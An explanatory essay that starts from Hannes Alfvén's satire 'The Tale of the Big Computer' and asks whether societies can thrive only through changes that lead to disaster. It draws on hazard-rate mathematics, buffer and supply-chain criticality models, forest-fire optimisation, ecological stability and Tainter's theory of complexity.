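# Can a society work well only through changes that lead to disaster?

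## Where the question comes from and what would answer it

Hannes Alfvén's *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) is a short satirical novel about a world that computers run. The world prospers, then stops working within a few days and loses most of its people. The survivors try to find out why, and ask, among other things, whether a society can work well only through changes that lead to disaster. The same question applies to a bank that earns more by holding less cash in reserve, or a power company that cuts costs by keeping no idle generators. Both do better for a time by giving up something that would protect them in a bad year.

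Alfvén (1908–1995) was a Swedish plasma physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1970. His daughter Inger had asked him for a fairy tale for her five-year-old son, but his idea turned out to suit adults better, according to Triple Canopy's *The Tale of the Big Computer*, an essay on the book. He published the book in Sweden under the pseudonym Olof Johannesson, which kept it separate from his scientific work. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Johannesson, Olof*, Naomi Walford's English translation came out in 1968 as *The Great Computer* in London and *The Tale of the Big Computer* in New York, and a 1969 paperback was titled *The End of Man?* The Nobel Prize Museum's *Space Waves and a Tale* describes the book as a satire, and nothing in it is evidence about real societies. It is useful for how Alfvén set up the problem, because he gave the survivors several plausible explanations and took away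 the records they would have needed to choose between them.

### A world that stops

By the time of the breakdown, computers control the factories, transport, courts and hospitals. People order whatever they need through "teletotal", a network that combines telephone, radio and television. Governments no longer exist, because ministers approved the purchase of a new administrative computer and failed to see from its wiring diagram that it would replace them. Farming has largely disappeared because factories make the food. The narrator, a historian of the far future, calls the period singularly happy.

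Then teletotal stops responding. This has happened once or twice before, so nobody worries. It comes back, reports some faults and fails again. People who order food get the usual acknowledgement, but the food doesn't arrive. Light and heating go off almost simultaneously all over the world. Within about two days people are hungry and thirsty, and within a year most of them are dead.

Some of them try to restart the machinery by disconnecting the automatic controls and getting a few generating stations going, along with the factories they power. The factories soon run out of raw materials because the plants that supplied them are still idle. Then the power stations stop because there are no spare parts. This is a good reason to reserve the word *disaster* for a loss of function that ordinary repair does not undo. The earlier teletotal failures were not disasters in this sense, and even a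 very expensive one would not have been if engineers could mend it.

Most of those who survive the year live in the tropics, where fruit grows wild, or had gardened, fished or hunted as a hobby. One space settlement, a base on Mars, also survives. Transport from Earth had always been difficult, so its designers had made the base as independent as they could, and a recent delivery had left it with supplies for about two years. Such supplies are a *safety margin*, meaning spare time, stock, capacity or skill that absorbs a disturbance and looks like waste when nothing goes wrong. Earth had been getting rid of its margins for generations, through one *modification* after another. A modification is a deliberate change that people make to how a society, an organisation or a machine works, to keep or improve its performance. The planners replaced factory hands and clerks, then teachers and doctors,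 then managers and governments, and each time the system ran faster.

### Explanations that nobody could test

The survivors agree that the drive for maximum efficiency in manufacturing and distribution had left a few central computers running the whole world. A control system of that size tends to oscillate, with each correction causing a new disturbance. Specialists had studied the problem and believed they had it under control.

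The survivors disagree about what caused the breakdown. Some suspect a control error, in which a central computer sent out a faulty signal that disturbed the power supply and cut off the computer's own current, so that it could not send a correcting signal. Others think the trouble began with a small fault at the edge of the network. The central computers dealt with such faults by diverting other machines from their normal work to help with the calculation, and this time they may have mistakenly diverted the machines that controlled the power supply.

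A more political explanation is that the officials who ran the reorganisation fought one another. They had abolished every occupation but their own, so the only posts left to abolish were each other's. They split into factions and prepared for the struggle by bringing more and more factories under the direct control of the central computers. Then they attacked one another's data systems with streams of signals. The fight may have lasted less than a second. A related explanation is the steady growth of bureaucracy, which must stop when every citizen has become a bureaucrat. Its supporters cite Parkinson's Law, the half-joking rule that offices expand whatever the amount of work.

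Some of these accounts are compatible. The control error and the diverted machines are triggers, and the struggle among the officials is another. That struggle and the growth of bureaucracy each give a reason why a trigger had to come sooner or later. Some survivors make this point themselves, arguing that a run of unlucky accidents may well have started the collapse, but that a sound society would have survived it. This leads them to ask whether a society of this sort could "function admirably for a certain time", but only through "modifications which led inevitably to disaster".

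They never establish what caused the disaster. The chaos destroyed most of the evidence, and people looking for food and firewood had no time to save documents. SF Encyclopedia, however, gives human intervention as the cause, and in Triple Canopy it is a tiny human error that set off a chain reaction. A historian of technology at KTH in Stockholm, who sought money for a new edition on the funding site Manifund (2024), reads the book as a story of systemic collapse in the bureaucracy. Each reading treats one possible cause as the answer, and people do much the same with real collapses when the records are thin.

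The survivors act anyway. They find that computer maintenance is quite easy to automate, and that someone had proposed this long before the disaster. The bill had failed, apparently because the officials who ran the maintenance service would have lost their power. The survivors conclude that people were the weak part, and they hand over to computers first the maintenance of computers, then the building of them, and finally every vital function. Their conclusion may be right, but the evidence for it is poor, and the source is not neutral, since in Triple Canopy's reading the narrator is a computer. The remedy is also another modification of the kind under suspicion, and if the control error was the true cause, the remedy does not address it.

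### Three claims of different strength

The survivors' question contains several claims that need very different evidence. The weakest, the *possibility claim*, is that some systems perform better because of changes that later destroy them. One well-documented case is enough to establish it.

According to the *tendency claim*, systems also drift towards changes of this kind under common pressures such as competition. A list of collapses cannot establish this, however long it is, because investigators study collapses more often than they study firms and states that made the same changes and came to no harm. Supporting the claim requires counting both, and showing that systems under heavier pressure drift further.

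The *inevitability claim*, which is the one that troubles the survivors, is that some kind of society can perform well only through such changes, and that no correction can prevent the disaster. Collapses alone can't prove this, however many there are, because a single counterexample would refute it. The counterexample could be a society of the relevant kind that did as well without such changes, or one that made them and repaired the damage in time. Supporters therefore need to explain the mechanism as well as cite cases. They also have to define the kind of society in advance, because if they could change the definition after each counterexample, nothing could count against the claim. Alfvén's survivors speak of a society "so constructed" but never settle whether they mean central control, full automation or a bureaucracy that has to grow.

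### Four conditions

An actual collapse supports the inevitability claim only if the society had really come to work better, the improvement required changes of this kind, those changes raised the danger, and no available correction would have prevented the disaster. For each condition, an investigator must rule out at least one ordinary alternative explanation.

Hindsight makes it harder to tell whether the gain was real. The years before a catastrophe look better in contrast with what followed, and Alfvén's narrator suspects that historians exaggerate the happiness of the lost society for this reason. The opposite mistake is as easy to make, since anyone who knows about the collapse can find signs of decline in every earlier statistic. Measurements taken before the collapse are therefore much better evidence than later memories.

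The second condition, that the gain required changes of this kind, fails wherever the cause was plain error. Suppose the central computers did divert the power-supply machines by mistake. A rule exempting those machines would have taken almost no effort and made nobody less prosperous. The mistake would then have destroyed the society, though a similar society could have lived just as well without making it. The best test is whether any society performed as well without changes of this kind.

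The third condition requires a measure of danger. The *hazard rate* is the chance that a system still working at the start of a period fails during it. A collapse could also be explained by an outside shock or bad luck. If an asteroid would destroy a cautious society as surely as a stripped-down one, the collapse is no evidence about the effect of the modifications. Bad luck is harder to exclude, because a system with a low hazard rate sometimes fails in its first year, and nobody can tell from one failure whether the rate was low or high. Shock and weakness can also act together, as when a storm destroys a society that would have survived the same storm thirty years earlier. So the useful comparison is between the modified system and the unmodified one under the same shock.

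Most of the argument is likely to be about the last condition, that no available correction would have worked. "Available" has to mean that people knew of the remedy at the time, could afford it and could get it adopted. Hindsight can make remedies look more obvious than they were, but it can also make a collapse look inevitable when a cheap repair was available. The maintenance bill in Alfvén's story shows why availability is hard to judge. The technology existed, and the survivors think it might have averted the disaster or at least lessened it. An engineer would therefore say that a correction was available and the disaster was avoidable. A political scientist might answer that the reorganisation produced the officials who blocked the bill, and that a society of this type will always contain someone with the motive and the power to block its repair. The claim of inevitability holds only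 if the political scientist is right, including about the word "always".

### What "inevitable" means when every year carries some risk

The inevitability claim is trivially true if everything fails eventually. Hazard rate calculations show why this premise is too weak to be informative, and why it is sometimes false.

The measure comes from the study of lifespans. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* (2018) defines it for living things as the probability that a typical individual now alive will soon die. How it changes over a lifetime differs greatly between species. In humans, the death rate doubles about every ten years after the age of 35, according to Richmond and Roehner's *Predictive implications of Gompertz's law* (2015). In naked mole rats, it stays nearly constant. Some researchers expect it to fall with age for things that do not perish, such as technologies. Their expectation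 is based on the rule, described in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), that the remaining lifetime of such a thing grows in proportion to its present age.

Write h₁ for the hazard rate in the first year, h₂ for the second, and so on. To be working after t years, a system must get through every one of them, so its chance of survival is a product:

S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

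If the risk of failure stays at 1% a year, the chance of lasting a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, and the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 0.004%. The chance keeps shrinking towards zero, so failure is certain in the end.

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for helping to invent public-key cryptography, based a famous warning on this in *Nuclear War*. A man who plays Russian roulette once a day with a 600-chambered revolver has about a 5% chance of dying in the first month, and if he keeps playing he will eventually die. Adding chambers only delays his death. Hellman argued that every false alarm and every small war is like another pull of the trigger, and that over a century these risks make nuclear war "virtually inevitable". He thought it would remain inevitable even if the arsenals were halved. The formula partly supports him. A single cut in the yearly risk from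 1% to 0.5% raises the chance of surviving a century from 36.6% to about 61%, but eventual failure is still certain.

But the hazard need not stay constant. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, worked out that a system has a positive chance of lasting for ever only if its yearly chance of survival rises towards 100% fast enough. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% and falls by 5% of its value each year, to 0.95%, then 0.9025%. The yearly hazards add up to only 20%, about the risk of twenty years at the starting level, and roughly 82% of such systems never fail. Four paths with the same first-year hazard show how much survival depends on the hazard in later years.

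| Hazard after a first year at 1% | Still working after 100 years | Still working for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 36.6% | 0% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 94.9% | 0% |
| Falls by 5% of its value each year | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| Falls by 20% of its value each year | 95.1% | 95.1% |

In the path where the hazard is 1% divided by the number of the year, the hazard falls towards zero, but failure is still certain because the yearly risks add up without limit. (Lindy's law implies a hazard of this general form, inversely proportional to age.) Yet about 87% of these systems would still be working after a million years, so a failure that is mathematically certain can be of no practical interest.

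The steepest path in the table is an example that the physicist Richard Garwin applied to nuclear war, and the political scientist Joseph Nye quotes it in the ASPI Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). Nye recalls that the novelist C. P. Snow declared in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was a mathematical certainty. He also reports a common argument among campaigners for abolition, that halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero. That is true, but if the risk started at 1%, the total risk for all time would be about 2%. Nye's main objection to Hellman's style of reasoning is that years are not independent tosses of a coin. He thinks war was less likely in 1963 because it had come so close in 1962. Frightened people make corrections, but the formula doesn't measure how reliably they do so, which is an empirical question.

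Eubanks adds that a population can protect itself by making independent copies. One extra copy a year is enough to give it a chance of lasting forever, even when each copy has an even chance of failing within the year. But Eubanks warns that this protection vanishes if there is any constant yearly chance, however small, of an event that destroys all the copies together. In Alfvén's world, the network failed everywhere at once, so it was in effect a single copy, and the Mars base was a second.

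A hazard can also rise while everything appears to go well. Suppose a society's hazard starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every ten years, as human mortality does. The society has about a 65% chance of getting through its first fifty years without a failure, but by then the yearly hazard has reached 3.2%, thirty-two times its starting level. A rise of this sort that the usual performance figures do not show is a *hidden trajectory*. The survivors seem to fear one when they say that their society could work admirably for a time.

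A supporter of the inevitability claim has to show that the changes themselves raise the hazard, or keep it high, enough to make failure nearly certain within a період people care about. The changes have to be compared with something the society could really have done instead, and standing still also carries risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study human extinction or an equally permanent loss, which is a narrower danger than disaster in general. In their model, a civilisation has some chance of lasting only if its total risk over all future time is finite. One that stops developing at a level with any hazard keeps that hazard for ever and is certain to fail. They suggest that if the world went back to 1924 over and over again, one of the replays would presumably end in catastrophe. The 2025 version of the paper criticises earlier work that treats stagnation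 as perfectly safe, and concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero.

Their paper also includes a small example in which disaster really can be inevitable. Technology raises the hazard in proportion to (1 + t)ᵏ, where t is time, while protective measures shrink it in proportion to 1/(1 + t)². If k is below 1, the total risk is finite and survival is possible. If k is above 1, society is more productive at every date, but the total risk is infinite and the same protective measures leave no chance of lasting survival. This result assumes that the protective measures follow a fixed timetable, an assumption Trammell and Aschenbrenner later drop. A richer society gives up less that it values when it spends on safety, and has more to lose if it doesn't. If that effect is strong enough, the hazard under the best policy rises at first and then falls fast enough to leave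 a chance of lasting survival. The same growth can therefore end in survival or disaster, depending on whether society keeps adjusting its protective measures as it grows.

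## Mathematical models in which efficiency uses up safety margins

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, survival depended on whether protective measures kept pace with growth, but the example did not explain why people would let protection fall behind. Several mathematical models offer an explanation. Some cover railways and supply chains, one covers a forest, and others cover any large system whose parts affect one another. In most of them, an *optimisation*, a change people choose because it raises a measured result or lowers a cost, also uses up a safety margin.

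A model of this kind is a calculation about an imaginary system. Its conclusion is true of any real system that meets its assumptions, and no case history gives the same certainty. But only data can show whether any real system meets them, and so far there are few data.

### Spare minutes in a timetable

A train often has to wait for another train that is bringing its driver, its carriages or some of its passengers. Planners therefore leave a few spare minutes between the arrival and the departure. These minutes are a *buffer*, a safety margin in the form of time. Moran, Pijpers and colleagues (2023), in *Critical fragility in socio-technical systems*, describe a simple rule for how lateness spreads through such a system:

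new delay = max(0, worst incoming delay − B) + shock

B is the buffer, and the shock is any new delay. Suppose a train waits for two others, which arrive 4 and 7 minutes late, and then loses a minute to a jammed door. Only the 7-minute delay matters, because the other train has already arrived by then. A 5-minute buffer absorbs 5 of the 7 minutes and the door adds 1, so the train leaves 3 minutes late. With a 2-minute buffer, it leaves 6 minutes late. On a day without delays, though, the tighter timetable saves everyone 3 minutes.

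The train's own lateness becomes an incoming delay for the trains that wait for it, and so on down the line. Whether delays die out depends on the *critical point*, the value of a margin or other setting below which disturbances grow instead of dying out. Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues (2023), in *Timeliness criticality in complex systems*, calculated it for a very large network in which every task waits for K others, picked at random. They assumed that small shocks are common and large ones increasingly rare (an exponential distribution). With the average shock as the unit of time, the critical buffer Bc is the larger solution of this equation:

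Bc × e^(1 − Bc) = 1/K

| Number of tasks each task waits for (K) | Critical buffer, in average shocks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.68 |
| 5 | 3.99 |
| 10 | 4.89 |
| 100 | 7.64 |

A larger K requires a larger buffer because the longest of several delays tends to be longer than a single delay picked at random. But the required buffer grows slowly, rising by only 56% when the number of dependencies goes from 10 to 100.

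When the buffer B is below the critical value Bc, the average delay grows by Bc − B at every step. With K = 2 and an average shock of one minute, a buffer of 2.7 minutes keeps delays within bounds however long the chain of trains. If the buffer is twelve seconds shorter, at 2.5 minutes, delays keep growing and reach about 18 minutes after a hundred steps. With a buffer of 2 minutes, they exceed an hour over the same number of steps.

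Operators have good reasons to cut those twelve seconds. Shorter stops let a railway carry more passengers on the same track, and fewer standby crews cost less in wages. The French physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud (2024), in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, points out that while the buffer stays above the critical point, cuts cause only small, occasional disruptions, so operators feel justified in cutting again. A long run of good service also makes the remaining buffer look unnecessary. For these reasons Moran and colleagues expect operators to end up close to the critical point. However, the modeller chooses the value of B in the equation, so the drift towards the critical point is a separate argument about how managers behave.

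The model best supports the third of the four conditions for inevitability, that the changes raise the danger. Once the buffer is too small, ordinary shocks are enough to make the whole network late. The first condition, that the gain is real, is plausible, but the equation has no term for the gain.

The model gives much weaker support to the second condition, that the gain required changes of this kind. Because the critical buffer is a multiple of the average shock, a railway that halves its average shock, for example with more reliable doors, can also halve its buffers without moving closer to a breakdown. The fourth condition, that no available correction would have worked, fails because the railway can restore the minutes it cut from its buffers. Bouchaud describes this kind of correction, in which regulators usually step in after a major breakdown and impose safeguards. This produces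 a cycle of trimming, breakdown and repair. A dispatcher can also cancel a late train, and a night without service resets the whole timetable, but the simple rule includes neither.

### Stock in a warehouse

A reserve of parts absorbs delays, as spare minutes do, but a run of bad deliveries can use it up, and the firm then has to rebuild it. Martin, Moran and colleagues (2026) built a model of an economy around such reserves in *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks*.

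Each firm makes one product and needs inputs from K other firms. It has no substitutes for them, so its scarcest input limits its output. Each period, random shocks make some firms more productive and others less. Firms order enough for their planned production plus a reserve of κ (kappa) periods. When κ is 0, firms work "just in time" and hold only what they are about to use. When κ is 2, a firm can keep going for three periods without a delivery. Some of the stock spoils each period. Firms also adjust their plans to their recent output, so a shortage can start a downward spiral in which one firm produces less, its customers run short and lower their own plans, and they then have less to sell to other firms.

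In the simulations, the outcome depended on the size of the reserve and the size of the shocks. With a large enough reserve of stock, output fluctuated around a steady level. The economy was *resilient*, meaning it could absorb a disturbance and return to normal working. Below a critical reserve, a large economy almost certainly collapses in finite time. This is a disaster in the strict sense, because every firm's output falls to practically nothing and never recovers.

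In the model, even a well-stocked economy with a finite number of firms eventually collapses, because a bad enough run of shocks is certain to occur. This makes collapse inevitable only in a trivial sense. With reserves above the critical level, the time before collapse grows without limit as the economy gets larger, whereas below that level it stays bounded however large the economy is.

That time can still be long. For a simplified version with goods that spoil almost at once, Martin and colleagues found that the time to collapse is roughly

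σc / (σ − σc)

periods, where σ (sigma) is the size of the shocks and σc is the largest size that the reserves can handle. If the shocks are 10% above the limit, the economy lasts about 10 periods. If they are 1% above, it lasts about 100, and at 0.1% about 1,000. An economy could therefore work well for a long time after firms had cut their stocks too far, which is close to what Alfvén's survivors feared. But the trajectory is not completely hidden, because output becomes much more volatile as the economy approaches the boundary from the safe side.

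In the model, cutting stock brings a modest gain. Households consume the same amount whatever the size of the reserve, but firms have to produce extra to replace stock that spoils. With the settings of one of the main simulations and no shocks, the steady-state equation implies that cutting the reserve from 2.6 periods to 1.1 would let firms meet the same demand with about 8% less production. Real firms would also save on storage and finance, which the model leaves out. More stock does not always make the economy safer. If productivity is too low to fill the warehouses and replace the losses, the economy has no steady state, and if the shocks are large enough, no reserve can prevent a collapse.

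The model has no prices. An economist might object that prices would prevent the spiral, since a scarce part becomes expensive and people find ways to use less of it. Martin and colleagues answer that in the short run a high price cannot create parts that don't exist. They cite François Geerolf's calculation about the European gas crisis of 2022. In a standard model, prices would have had to rise 35-fold to balance supply and demand on their own, but in practice much of the adjustment came from rationing and lost demand. This is a good reason to leave prices out of a model of the first few weeks of a shortage, but a weaker reason to leave them out over the years in which firms decide how much stock to keep.

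The best remedy in the model is a choice of suppliers. Suppose a firm can buy each of its K inputs from M suppliers and always picks the one that is producing most. The fragile regime disappears once M exceeds log K / log 2. With ten inputs, four suppliers of each would be enough; with a thousand inputs, ten suppliers of each would be. With fewer suppliers, the economy can withstand shocks about √M times as large as it could without the choice.

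This seems to defeat the claim that disaster is inevitable, because the firms could keep their low stocks and still avoid the collapse. But spare suppliers are also a safety margin, and a firm gives up that margin when it signs an exclusive contract to get better terms. The result also depends on suppliers running into trouble independently and on firms switching before the crisis spreads. Martin and colleagues call the assumptions of independence and instant switching unrealistic. A pandemic that closes all four suppliers at once has the same effect as Eubanks's event that destroys every copy at once.

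### A forest planned for the expected fire

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, examine optimisation in which planners put protection where they expect to need it and use less of it elsewhere. Their example is a forest on a square grid. A forester, who knows that sparks are more likely in some places than in others, decides which squares to plant, and then a spark lands somewhere. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards.

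If the forester plants at random, denser planting raises the yield only until the trees join into one huge patch. After that the yield falls, because a single spark can burn most of the forest. Planning gives much better results. Carlson and Doyle used a procedure that adds trees one at a time, always in the square that increases the expected yield most, and it reached yields above 0.9 on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. The trees formed compact patches separated by firebreaks, lines of empty ground that a fire cannot cross. Firebreaks take up land that could grow trees, so the forester gets the best yield by making many where sparks are common and few where they are rare.

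Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) solved a version of this model exactly in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*. If p is the chance of a spark per unit of area, the best patch size on a flat surface is proportional to 1/p^(2/3). So where sparks are eight times rarer, patches should be four times as large. A spark is then half as likely to hit a given large patch as a given small one, but burns four times the area if it does. As a result, very large fires are far more common than they would be under a bell curve. Their frequency follows a *power law*, in which every tenfold increase in size cuts the frequency by the same factor.

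Carlson and Doyle call this state highly optimized tolerance. The forest copes very well with the sparks its planner expected and badly with others. In the example above, a large patch is half as likely to burn as a small one, but it becomes four times as likely if sparks are equally likely everywhere. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also let the fire through. A forest planted at random has neither weakness because it has no plan that such changes could upset.

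At the same density, the planned forest has much smaller fires on average than the random one. Planning reduced the danger from expected sparks but increased the danger from unexpected ones, so its overall effect depends on how often the pattern of sparks changes. The model has no figure for this, so it leaves the third condition open. Carlson and Doyle say the model isn't meant to be a realistic picture of any system and has little to do with forest management, but they think many engineered systems share this trade-off. A computer network, for example, can survive the loss of a router but is very sensitive to errors in its software.

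### What caution costs

Newman and colleagues argued that maximising the yield is a poor goal even if the sparks never change and every firebreak is perfect. An average treats one total loss as no worse than ten losses of a tenth, although a forester can recover from the small losses and may not recover from the total one. They therefore gave the forester a dislike of large losses. If a fire burns a share s of the forest, the value of the outcome is

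u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

where α (alpha) sets how cautious the forester is. With α = 1, the forester cares only about the average yield. With α = −1, losing nothing has a value of −1, losing half the forest −2, losing 90% −10 and losing 99% −100, and a total loss is infinitely bad. Such a forester breaks up the largest patches, even though sparks seldom land there.

This caution lowered the average yield by less than 2%. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the mean yield was 0.904 for a forester who cared only about the average, 0.900 with α = −3, and 0.888 with α = −5. Total losses disappeared, and large fires became much rarer.

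This is a strong counterexample to the inevitability claim, at least among models. The forest could perform almost as well without the risk of ruin, so the second condition fails. What this implies for other systems depends on how much performance caution sacrifices there. Newman and colleagues warn that the loss could be larger in other models, or in a forest where firebreaks are expensive. They show that the cautious design avoids the largest fires when everything goes to plan. It is only a conjecture that the design also copes better with gaps in firebreaks and changed sparks, but a reasonable one, because two small patches that merge still make a fairly small patch.

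Foresters may still not choose the safer design, even though it lowers the average yield only slightly. If buyers and lenders reward only the average yield, a forester who gets 0.904 has a slight advantage over one who gets 0.900, perhaps for many years. Newman and colleagues suggest that blind evolution might favour the highest yield in the same way, but that it might select the more robust designs over long periods.

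### How many connections a system can bear

In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, published a condition for stability that has nothing to do with buffers or fires. He imagined an ecosystem of S species, each of which would return to its normal numbers if it had no contact with the others. He then let them affect one another at random. C is the chance that one species directly affects another, and σ is now the typical strength of such an effect, compared with the species' own tendency to return to normal. For a large number of species, the system is almost certainly stable if

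σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1. If σ is 0.25 and C is 0.2, the limit is 80 species. With 160 species, the system would stay stable only if C fell below 0.1 or σ fell below about 0.18. The safety margin here is the distance from 1, and every new species or connection uses up some of it.

May's condition is about small disturbances, which grow if the system is unstable. It doesn't predict whether the system will then lose a few species or most of them. A system that passes the stability test can also still collapse. Martin and colleagues chose settings at which their model economy recovers from any small, uniform disturbance, but below the critical reserve it still collapsed under ordinary random shocks.

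The random wiring is a more serious problem. Carlson and Doyle argue that random versions of engineered systems are so unlike the real ones that comparing them is almost absurd. A random road system would have no lanes or traffic laws, and it would jam at a small fraction of the traffic that real highways carry. Engineers look for the rare arrangements that work, and natural selection also favors such arrangements. A condition that holds for almost all random systems may therefore not hold for the ones that people build. The condition does show that a system cannot keep adding connections of the same strength at random and remain stable.

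Bouchaud describes a related argument about economies, which he developed with José Moran. In the simplest version, a firm turns one unit of each of its K inputs into z units of its product, where z is its productivity. If K is 6 and z is 18, six units go in and eighteen come out, which leaves plenty for households. If more complicated technology raises K to 18 while z stays the same, firms use up everything they make. Before that point, small changes in productivity begin to have large effects, and some firms go bankrupt. New firms that join the network have a similar effect. Bouchaud concludes that a growing economy becomes less and less stable unless productivity also rises.

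This model resembles the survivors' question more closely than the others do, because growth itself creates the danger. But it depends on firms having few substitutes for their inputs. Many economists use the Cobb–Douglas production function, in which firms can replace one input with another fairly easily. With that function, the economy has a workable equilibrium for any network and any level of productivity. The model also depends on markets reaching equilibrium at once, which Bouchaud himself calls a heroic assumption. Even within the model, rising productivity restores the safety margin. Bouchaud expects productivity to stay near the minimum that keeps the economy going, because raising it is costly, but he acknowledges that this is a postulate.

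### What would push a system to its critical point

The Danish physicist Per Bak argued that some systems move to their critical point through their normal working, without anyone setting them there. He called this *self-organised criticality*. His best-known example is a pile of sand to which grains fall one at a time. As the slope becomes steeper, each rolling grain sets more grains moving. If each grain directly sets R others moving on average, the average slide involves 1/(1 − R) grains, which is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. Once R is above 1, a slide can run through the whole pile. That flattens the slope, and the process starts again.

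Something has to push a railway or an economy toward the critical point, as falling sand does in the sandpile model, and the usual candidate is competition. Bak made the first attempt in 1993 with Kan Chen, José Scheinkman and Michael Woodford. Bouchaud objects that they chose production rules that made the model critical from the start, so it could not show how real supply chains would become critical. The later models have much the same gap. Moran and colleagues choose the size of the buffer, and Martin and colleagues choose the size of the reserve. Both groups derive the effects of a smaller margin, but they argue only in words that competition would reduce it, and it is an assumption that competition would shrink it all the way to the critical point.

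Part of that assumption is easy to defend. Suppose a reserve of parts costs a firm 1 million dollars a year, and a shortage without it would cost the firm 20 million. The reserve pays for itself if the chance of a shortage is above 5% a year. If the same shortage would also cost the firm's customers 80 million, the reserve is worth its cost to the firm and customers combined if the chance is above 1%. Between 1% and 5%, the firm saves money by getting rid of the reserve, and its customers bear most of the risk. So firms will tend to hold too little stock when they don't pay for the harm that shortages cause their customers.

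But firms won't necessarily keep cutting inventories until they reach the critical point. A firm stops when shortages become frequent enough to cost it more than storage does, which can happen well before or well after that point. Growing volatility near the critical point gives firms a reason to stop sooner. Long calm periods can encourage further cuts, because managers who have seen no shortages for years may put the chance of one close to zero. Moran and colleagues say the pandemic and the war in Ukraine led firms to bring production closer to home and find additional suppliers. They see no guarantee that firms will keep these protections after another long calm, and they compare the pattern to the economist Hyman Minsky's account of financial crises.

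People's corrections can hold a system near its critical point. In Bouchaud's example, people take precautions when an epidemic spreads and relax when it recedes, so each infected person ends up infecting about one other. This state between safety and disaster may be the most common result where people respond to trouble at all. Bouchaud also describes a mathematical model of a person balancing a long stick on a fingertip. The steadier the stick, the less the person can learn from its movements about how fast it would fall, so good control is followed by occasional large mistakes. In both cases the correction works most of the time. For disaster to be inevitable, one of the swings would have to be large enough to destroy people's ability to correct the next one.

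### Evidence from trains, flights and firms

Delays do spread through real networks. On 3 February 2012, after a night of winter weather, scattered delays on the Dutch railways grew worse through the day, until controllers could no longer keep track of the network and a significant part of it shut down. Moran and colleagues use the case as an illustration. It fits their model, but it also fits a simpler account in which the weather kept causing new faults. Telling the two apart would require comparing similar weather under tighter and looser timetables.

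*Phase Synchronization in Railway Timetables* (2010) comes closer to such a comparison. In its data, timetables that synchronise arrivals and departures more closely are less robust to delays. The study also models how delays spread, and the sizes of the resulting cascades have an exponential tail, so very large ones are extremely rare. In the model by Moran and colleagues, by contrast, cascades of all sizes occur near the critical point. Delays spread by different rules in the two models, so neither result refutes the other. Still, the comparison shows that a timetable can become less robust without approaching a breakdown of the entire network.

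Belkoura and Zanin (2016), in *Phase changes in delay propagation networks*, analysed flights across Europe in 2011. They found a critical size of delay at which the network of influences changes form, so that abnormal delays spread along different routes from normal ones. This threshold is in the size of the disturbance, whereas the buffer model predicts a threshold in the size of the margin. A year of flights can test that prediction only if researchers also compare schedules with different amounts of slack.

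The evidence on supply chains is similar. Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues used their model to simulate delays on real production networks and found a critical point there too. This answers the objection about random wiring, at least for this model, but it doesn't show that any actual economy is close to its critical point. Martin and colleagues cite a study of French firms by Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean, which found that firms with low inventories or few alternative suppliers lost substantially more output during the Covid-19 disruptions. This is good evidence that margins protect the firms that have them, and it means that competition doesn't always reward the leanest firm. But it doesn't show whether the whole economy has a critical reserve.

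The forest model fits the data less well. Newman and colleagues predict that on a flat surface, fires at least ten times as large should be about 32 times rarer. In records of real forest fires, they are only about three times rarer, so very large fires are much more common than the model implies. Carlson and Doyle also warn against treating a power law as proof of any one mechanism, since planned forests and systems at a critical point both produce power laws.

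The main argument that economies sit near a critical point is indirect. National output fluctuates more than standard models can easily explain. Yearly growth in the United States has averaged about 3% since 1950, with typical swings of 2.5 percentage points, according to Bouchaud's *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026). An economy near its critical point would produce such swings by amplifying small shocks. But the economist Xavier Gabaix proposed another explanation, that a few giant firms have troubles too large to average out. Bouchaud thinks the burden of proof is on those who believe that economies settle quickly into equilibrium, yet he calls his own models "plausible generative scenarios, not established truths" and says that there is no conclusive evidence.

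A decisive test would follow one network as its margins shrink and check whether delays or shortages jump at the predicted value. According to Martin and colleagues, testing an economy this way would require measuring the ratio of inventories to sales, the number of alternative suppliers, how quickly inputs spoil, the volatility of output and the frequency of crashes. They leave that work for the future.

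## Theories of societies that need ever more change to keep working

In the models of safety margins, people have a choice, since a railway that cuts its spare minutes could have kept them. Some theories of society allow much less choice. They hold that a society has to keep changing just to go on working, because new problems keep arriving, because offices grow whatever their workload, or because growth leads to a point where the society must change or break down. This would justify the word "only" in the survivors' question but not yet "inevitably", since a society might always have to keep changing and still survive.

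### Complexity and its falling returns

The American anthropologist Joseph Tainter made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. To deal with raids, for example, a kingdom sets up a standing army, then a tax office to pay the army, then inspectors to watch the tax office. Each addition uses labour and food. The early ones are usually well worth it, because people start with the solutions that need the fewest resources, but later ones use more and achieve less. Economists would say that complexity has a falling *marginal return*, the extra benefit from one more unit of spending.

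Suppose that spending C on complexity brings a total benefit of 20√C.

| Spending on complexity | Total benefit | Surplus | Benefit of one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 75 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 225 | 300 | 75 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 400 | 0 | 0.5 |

The surplus is a safety margin that a society can live on in a bad year. It is largest when spending is 100, and nothing in the table makes a society spend more. Tainter's argument therefore needs a steady supply of new problems as well as falling returns. *A dynamic network model of societal complexity and resilience* (2021) describes complexity in his theory as increasing in response to stress and feeding its own increase. When a new enemy appears, the kingdom spends more to keep what it already has, and that spending causes new stresses.

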